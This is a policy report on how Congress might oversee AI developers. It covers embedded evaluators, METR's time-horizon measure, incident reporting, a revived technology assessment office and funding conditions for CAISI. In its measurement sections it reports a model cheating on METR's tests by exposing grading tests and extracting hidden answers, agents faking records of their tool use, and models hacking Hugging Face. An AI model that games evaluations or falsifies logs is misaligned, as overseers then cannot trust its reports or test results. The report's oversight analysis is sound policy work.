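In June 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began requiring seven days' notice for congressional visits to its detention facilities. Twelve House Democrats led by Joe Neguse of Colorado sued on July 30 (The Dispute Index, *Neguse v. ICE*, 2026). Judge Jia Cobb blocked the rule on December 17.

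On January 8, 2026, Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, reissued the rule and told ICE to enforce it only with money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 budget law that did not contain the clause. Two days later, officials turned three Minnesota Democrats away from a facility near Minneapolis. The members' lawyers say the department disclosed the new rule only afterwards.

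Noem's argument depended on keeping the two sources of funding separate. On February 2, Cobb found that at least some of the resources used for the rule came from the restricted appropriations, including contracts that predated the 2025 law, according to Common Dreams' *Judge Rules Against Kristi Noem Order Seeking to Block Lawmakers*. Cobb temporarily blocked the rule, but Noem issued an identical one the same day, saying the restricted funding had lapsed.

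Cobb halted that version on March 2. Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026) reports that she found the department had used its annual appropriations to pay various staff who worked on the policy. A later lapse in funding did not change what the law had required when Noem acted. Cobb also noted that the government had offered no concrete examples of safety problems caused by unannounced visits.

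The government appealed, and on May 8 three appeals judges unanimously refused to let it enforce the rule during the appeal. One of them, Neomi Rao, thought the members had no standing, or right to bring the case. She called the decision a "close call", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Court blocks limits on lawmaker visits to immigration detention facilities*. Law360's *DOJ Says House Dems Can't Sue Over ICE Visit Notice Rule* reports that the Justice Department has since urged the court to throw the suit out. The court scheduled arguments for November 3. If Rao's view prevailed, the clause would remain law, but individual members might be unable to enforce it.

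A similar clause could open government AI laboratories, and computing centers that contractors run for the government, to legislators. Congress should write it to cover money from any law, since Noem found a second source of funding within months of the first lawsuit. Congress should also specify who can sue, although the Constitution limits its power to decide that.

The clause would have no effect at a privately funded data center, but a government could ask for access in return for something the owner wants. The Salem Township site was on the governor's list for faster state permits, and Pennsylvania could have made a tour of the finished buildings a condition of that help. A lease of federal land could include similar terms. But legislators would not learn much about the models by walking through the building.

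### Inspectors with technical skills

Legislators can rely on specialists who have more time and can interpret the logs, but most of these specialists don't work for the legislature. The main exception is the Government Accountability Office, formerly the General Accounting Office, which reports to Congress and whose auditors examined the Super Collider. It has a legal right to see agencies' records and can examine many federal contractors' records about their contract work, but it has no general right to inspect a developer's privately funded training.

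CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, test models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had worked with both institutes and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates.

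Both institutes are part of government departments and publish only some of their work. Legislators can question the officials in charge, but they don't automatically receive the results.

Access to early versions matters because dangerous behavior can occur long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from demand for this work because evaluating models is its business, but its argument is convincing because the attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally.

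### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, speaking of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

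Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic says such evaluators will be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The letter's signatories may be protecting their own position, but an evaluator whose parent company sells services with Anthropic would have an obvious reason to avoid offending it.

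Control over publication has been harder to settle. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published principles that give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible for a security flaw, but legislators would also learn about the problem later.

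OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Who receives the findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, with six people inside OpenAI for four months | The public, in two reports that OpenAI can ask to redact |
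| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Publication terms are not yet clear |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior, over six weeks | The public, with redactions; a board committee gets the full version |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These arrangements give outsiders more access than they had before. Transluce can read models' unedited reasoning and work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. But it also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders have the least chance of studying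 any other way.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asked readers to imagine an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

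Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in discussions unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm its own employees' complaints.

Some employees may keep quiet anyway. Weeks before the program began, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear limits what evaluators can learn from employees, even if OpenAI is right about the firings.

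Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. Mowshowitz welcomes the work because nobody forced OpenAI to allow it, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. His view seems fair, since the assessors have disclosed many of their limits and Altman did promise more. The limits may still be serious, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that they could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

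None of the published terms appears to require a report to Congress or any other legislature. Legislators can read the public versions and invite the evaluators to testify, as the Senate has done with the heads of Apollo and METR. They would have to ask OpenAI for the redacted parts or subpoena them.

Transluce's six weeks of work began in early December and should end around mid-January, shortly after Democrats take over the committees. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A new congressional chair could ask for a supervised reading of it. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment in early 2027. They are still negotiating the terms, so the chair could ask them to include access to that report for a congressional committee.

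## How can legislators tell whether an AI project is making progress?

Legislators can use ordinary audits to find out whether a public AI project is on time and within budget. To judge whether its models are becoming more capable or safer, they need test results and incident records. Most of these come from developers or from evaluators who depend on developers for access. Few members of Congress can interpret the results without help, and in 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it the most detailed technical advice.

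### Milestones, budgets and audits

A large public project normally starts with a baseline, an approved estimate of its cost and completion date. Managers divide the work into milestones, such as finishing a building or installing half the computers. Auditors then compare what the project has spent and completed with the baseline. They struggled to do this for the Super Collider.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a bill that requires agencies to notify the committee immediately when they identify a program cost overrun of more than 10 percent. The committee also directs the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to keep reviewing large NASA projects and the major research facilities that the National Science Foundation builds, and to report twice a year.

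Suppose the National Science Foundation built a $400 million computing center for AI researchers. It would have to tell the committee as soon as it expected the cost to pass $440 million, and GAO could check its explanation for the increase. Members would then have time to change the plan before the money ran out.

Legislators can't learn much about what a model can do from whether the project is on budget. A developer chooses roughly how much computing power a training run will use, so it can predict the cost fairly well. It has more trouble predicting which abilities the model will have, and the accounts don't show whether the model hides its mistakes. A run could finish early and under budget and still produce a model that breaks into other companies' computers.

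Schedules can discourage caution. Engineers who stop a run to investigate strange behavior will probably miss their next milestone. The Senate bill bars award fees for contractors whose performance is below satisfactory, which makes sense for satellite contracts. If an AI contract measured performance only by delivery dates, the same rule would give the contractor a reason to continue the run without investigating. Congress could avoid this by making an outside safety test one of the milestones and allowing extra time when the test finds a problem.

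### What developers and evaluators measure

The most familiar measure of AI progress is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Developers usually run several themselves and publish the scores when they release a model. A high score may mean that the answers were in the model's training data. Scores also depend on which tools the model could use and how many attempts it had. Once models get nearly everything right, the benchmark can no longer show whether they are improving.

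A company can also submit a different model for testing from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 model on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. A committee should therefore ask which version produced a score, who ran the test and which results the company left out.

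METR, the nonprofit whose researchers examined the Hugging Face attack, publishes a measure that is easier to explain to a legislator. Its "50% time horizon" estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the figure is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that would take a skilled person two hours, and it would fail about half of such tasks.

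The tasks involve software, so the results may not carry over to other work. The collection also has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. The measure is therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which legislators most want to know about.

Incident counts seem closer to what legislators care about, but they come mainly from developers and cover only what developers notice and choose to report. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter in which seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House said that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its models had hacked Hugging Face. They wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern".

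A rising incident count can mean that models are behaving worse, that the company is monitoring them more closely or that it is running more agents. Ten incidents in a million runs is a lower rate than five in 100,000, but the comparison is fair only if both companies monitored their runs equally closely. The records may also be wrong. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, METR and Redwood Research found that agents had successfully faked records of their own tool use in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale.

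Developers also produce their own figures on how much of their research AI performs. These figures matter because AI that speeds up research could bring the next models sooner than legislators expect. But each company chooses what to count. Suppose a company's engineers still make 100 changes to its code each week, as they did before, and AI now makes another 300. The company could truthfully say that AI makes 75% of its changes. Its research would not necessarily be four times as fast, because the AI's changes might be small or people might spend hours checking them.

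A committee could learn more by asking how long the company takes to finish comparable research projects and how often people have to step in. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has been reworking a bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. An auditor could at least check that a company defined its figures the same way each year.

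### 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different estimates. METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. On one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

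METR normally gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Few of the tasks are long, so how those few are scored can change the time horizon a great deal.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
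| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it avoided, although finding a flaw in the test takes some skill. Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

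A committee member could reasonably conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol can do some software work that would take a skilled person many hours, that it cheated often in METR's tests, and that those tests were no longer good enough to measure it precisely.

She could not conclude that the model could work alone for 11 hours, or that it would cheat as often for an ordinary customer, since METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect the cheating rate. She should also be suspicious of anyone who cites only one number, even if they quote METR accurately. A company lobbying for lighter rules could cite 11 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, while a campaigner for a pause could cite 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

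Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with an older model doesn't solve the problem. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range slightly overlaps the bottom of GPT-5.6 Sol's range under the standard method. METR also changed its tasks between the two estimates. The newer model is probably better, but the member shouldn't calculate a rate of progress from these two figures.

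METR still drew a conclusion about risk from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, and did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on the developer's own numbers. METR also tested mainly what the model could do, and much less whether it would behave as OpenAI intended.

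OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR said it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A legislator who wants to rely on the evaluation should ask METR to say, preferably under oath, whether anything important was missing.

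METR found the model's obvious misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment and report them to METR, it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models seemed to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The argument makes sense, although OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack the next month, which weakens it somewhat. The argument also means that a committee can't treat a fall in reported misbehavior as proof of progress on safety unless it knows how well the company was looking for misbehavior.

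### Technical advice for legislators

In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that "Congress is obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI development than the people doing it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He concluded that regulation had to be a partnership with the industry. Johnson is right that developers know more, but legislators can ask why an evaluator got three answers without knowing how to build a model, as long as somebody other than the developer can explain those answers to them.

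Some members have studied the technology themselves. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has been working toward a master's degree in computer science. In 2026 he guessed that perhaps 25 of about 430 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy, and he attributed the low number to members' lack of technical backgrounds, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*.

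Congress once had an office for this problem, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created by law in 1972 to study new technologies in depth. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw OTA, and its reports normally set out options without recommending one. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own account, contrasts this work with GAO's evaluations of existing programs and the Congressional Research Service's quick answers to members' questions.

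The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could advise Congress on whether a project was likely to work, which budget audits usually don't show. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote a prospect to serve as the basis of national policy. Congress might not have learned this by tracking whether the program met its deadlines.

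Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own staff. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA closed on September 29, 1995. Its closing notice (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996) lists 143 full-time staff, while *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reported the loss of 200 jobs and a saving of $22 million a year.

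Congress removed OTA's funding but never repealed the law that created it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group. A new Congress could therefore revive the office by appropriating money for it. Its last full budget was $37 million in 2019 dollars.

| Source of advice | Staff | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTA, 1995 | 143 full-time, or about 200 by other counts | $22 million |
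| Congressional Research Service, fiscal 2019 | 543 | $125 million |
| GAO, fiscal 2027 request | Equivalent of 3,210 full-time | $860 million in appropriations |
| GAO's science and technology team | More than 100 | Part of GAO's budget |

Most of the people in the table work on subjects other than AI. The Congressional Research Service covers everything Congress does. Its analysts explain policy and law but don't run their own tests of AI models.

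The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has done the most to replace the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. The team includes engineers and scientists, and its work ranges from assessing new technologies to auditing federal research, according to GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)*. John Sargent's history for the Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), describes an outside study that recommended strengthening GAO and the research service. The study did not cover reviving OTA, because Congress had already been building up GAO's capacity, so it can't show which option would have been better.

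Sargent reports that GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and planned to expand its new team from 49 analysts to 140. The team later passed 100, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. But GAO expects its 2027 budget request to support 10.2% fewer staff overall than it had at the end of fiscal 2024.

In 2025 Gene Dodaro, head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), warned that a proposed budget cut would force it to dismiss at least 2,200 people, or 63% of its workforce. MeriTalk reported that he also expected the cut to reverse Congress's effort to build its own technical expertise. Judging by GAO's 2027 budget request, Congress gave it about $812 million for 2026, so it avoided a cut that large. The threat may still have made it harder for GAO to recruit AI specialists, who have other offers.

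Other parliaments have kept smaller offices. The United Kingdom's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, set up in 1989, writes short briefings for both houses and has outside experts review them. The European Parliament has a panel of members that commissions longer studies, often from outside researchers. Both can help members understand a subject before a vote, but neither audits developers or tests their models.

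Reviving OTA would have one clear advantage over relying on GAO alone, because OTA's staff would not have to fit technology studies around a large program of audits. But OTA's studies often took more than a year, by which time a report on a frontier model would be out of date. A revived office could publish short reviews of major evaluations within a few weeks and keep the long studies for questions that change more slowly, such as how to verify a company's incident records.

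### A committee for AI

Members from both parties have proposed putting AI expertise in one committee. In February 2025 Jay Obernolte pushed for a House select committee and found that existing committees feared losing jurisdiction, according to Axios (2025). He said he wasn't trying to take it from them. The House still has no such committee.

Support for a Senate select committee grew after the incidents of summer 2026. On September 9, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders to create one with subpoena power and bipartisan leadership, according to his office's announcement, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico sent a similar request on September 24. In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado put the idea to both candidates for Senate Democratic leader while withholding his endorsement.

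One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, liked the proposal and spoke of a joint committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. A joint committee needs the approval of both chambers, while a select committee needs only one. Van Hollen then lost the leadership vote to Schumer, who had not said whether he supported the proposal.

Luján argued that the Senate needs a select committee on AI because AI affects too many subjects for any existing committee to handle. He listed cybersecurity, biotechnology, energy, financial markets and several others (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He also argued that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn but could not replace a lasting institution that builds expertise and conducts sustained oversight.

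The difficulty of measuring progress is a reason to give AI oversight to one dedicated committee. A committee that followed the same evaluations for several years would notice when METR changed its tasks or a company changed its definition of an incident. It could also have enough work for a few technical staff, which a committee that holds one AI hearing a year might not. Developers might benefit too, if they could explain an incident once instead of to five committees.

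Incoming committee leaders have been less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who expects to chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the plan. Ted Cruz, the current Commerce Committee chairman, said that moving the subject elsewhere "makes no sense". They are protecting their own power, but they also have a practical point. Their committees already have staff and draft bills, and a new committee would spend its first months hiring and arguing over its jurisdiction.

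Concentrating the work in a few members would also give lobbyists more reason to target them. House Democrats created a small commission on AI in December 2025, with Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on two existing committees, joined them, according to Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). The Lever, a news outlet, reviewed campaign records and found that the five had received outsized support from AI-linked political groups, executives and investors.

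Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, which carries The Lever's findings, reports that one industry group, Leading the Future, had $100 million to spend and endorsed Gottheimer. The group also spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. This doesn't prove that donations changed anyone's position, since donors often support politicians who already agree with them. But the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to promote the technology it oversaw, and an AI committee could do the same with the industry's encouragement.

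Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that earlier working groups and new committees failed to move AI bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. Those groups mostly lacked the power to compel evidence, so their failure is only weak evidence that a committee with subpoena power would fail too. It is better evidence that writing a plan doesn't persuade the committees that control the bills.

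The most workable version may be a select committee that investigates and makes recommendations until a fixed end date, while the existing committees continue to handle bills. Luján promised that his would "complement, not displace" their work, although his letter did not specify its membership or detailed jurisdiction. Such a committee would need subpoena power and seats for members of the existing committees, who might otherwise ignore its advice. House leaders could include one in the rules package that the new Congress adopts in January. Decisions on select committees are expected to appear in that package, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*.

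Congress could get better technical advice without first settling which committee has jurisdiction over AI. The Government Accountability Office already works for every committee, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment would too. Their specialists couldn't compel a developer to answer, but they could help a chair with subpoena power decide which records to demand.

### The new caucus and the new advisers

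The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is the easiest of these proposals to judge because it has already launched, on November 19. It has three co-chairs (George Whitesides of California, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Beyer) and began with 26 other founding members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers it notable that seven of the 26 are Republicans, because the White House opposes regulating AI.

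Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) says the caucus will develop and endorse bills, and will have developers, technical experts and officials brief members after serious incidents. The caucus also plans to connect congressional offices with outside experts and give members who don't sit on the relevant committees a way to contribute.

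That would be useful to a new member with no technical staff. The caucus has 29 members, close to Beyer's guess of how many were already paying attention, so it will have to attract others before it can change much. It also includes four of the five members of the Democrats' AI commission, so the worry about industry money applies to it too. Because its briefings are voluntary, it should invite an evaluator to each one, preferably one who has seen the company's records.

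Committees are hiring too. By the day after the election, the staff of Jamie Raskin, who expects to chair the House Judiciary Committee, had advertised for oversight and investigative lawyers, according to the National Law Review. Lawyers can get documents out of a company but may not know which ones matter, so Maggie Hassan's advertisement for an adviser on AI security and safety is a better sign. Still, one person can't check the work of several developers. The adviser could start by asking OpenAI for the reports of internal incidents it gave METR before the June evaluation.

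## How does a legislature attach conditions to public money for AI?

Congress attaches conditions to public money in the laws that provide it and in the committee documents that accompany those laws. It can set a minimum or maximum amount for an agency to spend, forbid a use, or withhold money until a report is submitted. Small differences in wording can change how much an agency must spend. CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 was a maximum, so its parent agency could spend less without violating the instruction.

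### From a request to a payment

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, first sends its budget request to the Commerce Department. Commerce sends a version to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and the president then sends Congress one budget for the whole government. The process takes so long that NIST works on several budgets at once. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that in June 2026 the agency had fiscal 2026 money to spend, was waiting for Congress to settle 2027 and was preparing for 2028.

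The president's request does not bind Congress, which normally authorizes a program in one law and funds it in another. Jay Obernolte's bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363, is an authorization. It would recommend $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total, but CAISI could not spend any of that until the appropriations committees provided it. The bill would still give CAISI some protection, because the Commerce Department set up the office without a law and a future secretary could close it the same way.

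CAISI gets its money from the yearly spending bill for commerce, justice and science. The fiscal 2026 bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill*. The votes came in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year the bill funded.

Once the president signs the bill, each agency has 45 days to send the appropriations committees a spending plan. OMB releases the money in installments. The agency then obligates it by making a legal commitment, such as signing a contract, and pays later. Money that NIST first requested in the spring of 2024 might therefore reach a testing contractor in the summer of 2026.

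Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, without a new spending law. A continuing resolution keeps agencies running at 2026 rates, and under 2026 conditions, until December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) generally bars agencies from using the money to start new projects. It makes exceptions for the census, the FBI, firefighting and many other activities, but none for NIST.

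### Five figures for CAISI

Congress instructed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research in fiscal 2026 and "up to" $10 million of that to expand its AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending. NIST would meet both the minimum and the maximum if CAISI received $4 million and other NIST researchers received $51 million.

| Amount | Where it comes from | Status in early December 2026 |
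| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $10 million | Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026 | Still the basis for CAISI's funding under the stopgap |
| $11.0 million | NIST's starting point for its 2027 request | The agency's own figure |
| $28.0 million | NIST's 2027 request | A proposal |
| $20 million a year | H.R. 9363 | A recommendation, if the bill becomes law |
| $100 million a year | Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |

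The first two rows should match but don't. NIST's planned increase is 155% if CAISI started with $11.0 million and 180% if it started with $10 million. Gates and Szakal do not explain the extra $1 million. NIST may be counting money that CAISI gets from elsewhere in the agency's budget. Anyone comparing years should use one baseline and should not treat a ceiling as proof of what CAISI spent.

NIST wants the increase so that CAISI can analyze leading Chinese models and lead government testing of commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats. But the same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, while CAISI's share would roughly triple, from 1.3% to 3.8%.

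H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million for CAISI, less than the administration requested. By passing the bill, CAISI's supporters could make the full request harder to fund, because House rules let a member object to an appropriation above the authorized amount. The House often waives this rule, and a larger appropriation is normally valid once it becomes law.

At the House science committee's June meeting on the bill, Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher sum but did not want to endanger the bill. FedScoop later reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

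Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, because CAISI could not make much use of $100 million if it couldn't hire enough people to run the tests.

Congress can find money in NIST's budget when members want it. In fiscal 2026, members directed about $663 million of the agency's $1.85 billion to projects they had chosen, many of them construction outside NIST. That is 66 times CAISI's maximum funding. These projects have supporters in particular districts, unlike CAISI, which is a model-testing office in the Commerce Department.

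The two chambers have proposed different totals for NIST in 2027. The House bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats say is $119 million less than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on November 12. A summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but does not list CAISI separately. Neither total determines what CAISI would receive.

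As of December 1, Congress had no final spending figure for CAISI, and it may not decide on one until January or later. Patty Murray, the Washington Democrat who expects to run Senate appropriations, wants another stopgap spending bill to last until the new majority takes over, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). One education lobbyist quoted in the article thinks the burst of Senate bills in November made a deal this year more likely.

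### Seven kinds of condition

The examples below come mostly from bills and committee documents for 2026 and 2027. Several of the 2027 conditions are still only proposals.

| Condition | Example | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | "No less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research | Protects a purpose from cuts within the agency |
| Ceiling | "Up to" $10 million for CAISI | Limits a purpose without guaranteeing it anything |
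| Funding limitation | No money to keep members of Congress out of detention facilities | Forbids a use |
| Fenced funds | 25% of a veterans' records program, held until a report arrives | Makes money depend on an act by the agency |
| Report language | A Treasury briefing on AI risks to banks within 180 days | Tells the agency what the committee expects |
| Reprogramming notice | A letter 30 days before moving more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less | Gives appropriators time to object |
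| Expiry date | $102 million of a trade agency's $590 million available until September 30, 2028 | Sets the last day for new commitments |

A condition's legal force depends mainly on where Congress puts it. The draft bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) would require the government to spend "not less than $16,400,000" on enforcing certain duties on Chinese imports. If Congress enacts those words, an official who spends less will break the law. CAISI's figures, by contrast, were in the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 act, and such statements do not normally bind an agency.

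The Supreme Court made clear in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that spending instructions in a committee report do not legally bind an agency unless Congress also writes them into law. The Indian Health Service had closed a program for disabled children in the Southwest. Committee reports had mentioned the program for years, but Congress had never written it into a spending law, so the Court held unanimously that the agency could use the money for other services.

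Congress can make a number in a committee document legally binding by referring to it in the act. The same draft bill provides $357.8 million for economic development and requires the department to spend it in the amounts listed in a table in the explanatory statement. A similar sentence could make CAISI's allocation binding, but it would leave NIST less room to adjust if CAISI couldn't hire quickly enough.

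Committees often use both the bill and the accompanying statement. The Senate's draft bill for the Treasury would require a cybersecurity spending plan within 30 days, but the request for a briefing on AI is only in the statement, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. The senators are worried that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at financial institutions. Treasury would probably give the briefing, since it will want money again the following year.

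Appropriators can also set both a minimum and a maximum. In its report on NASA's 2027 budget, the House committee wanted between $55.3 million and $97.5 million spent on commercial satellite data (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). A range like this might suit CAISI better than an "up to" amount, because it would guarantee a working budget while allowing for slow hiring.

Fencing funds, or withholding them until an agency meets a condition, puts more pressure on the agency than an ordinary reporting requirement. The Senate Appropriations Committee wants to hold back about $1.03 billion of the $4.12 billion it proposes for the Department of Veterans Affairs' new health records system. To get the rest, the department would have to report its full expected costs, a schedule for every site and any patient harm caused by the system, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators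 Propose $10.4B for VA IT, EHR Modernization*. Congress could do the same with a public AI project by requiring reports of incidents instead of patient harm.

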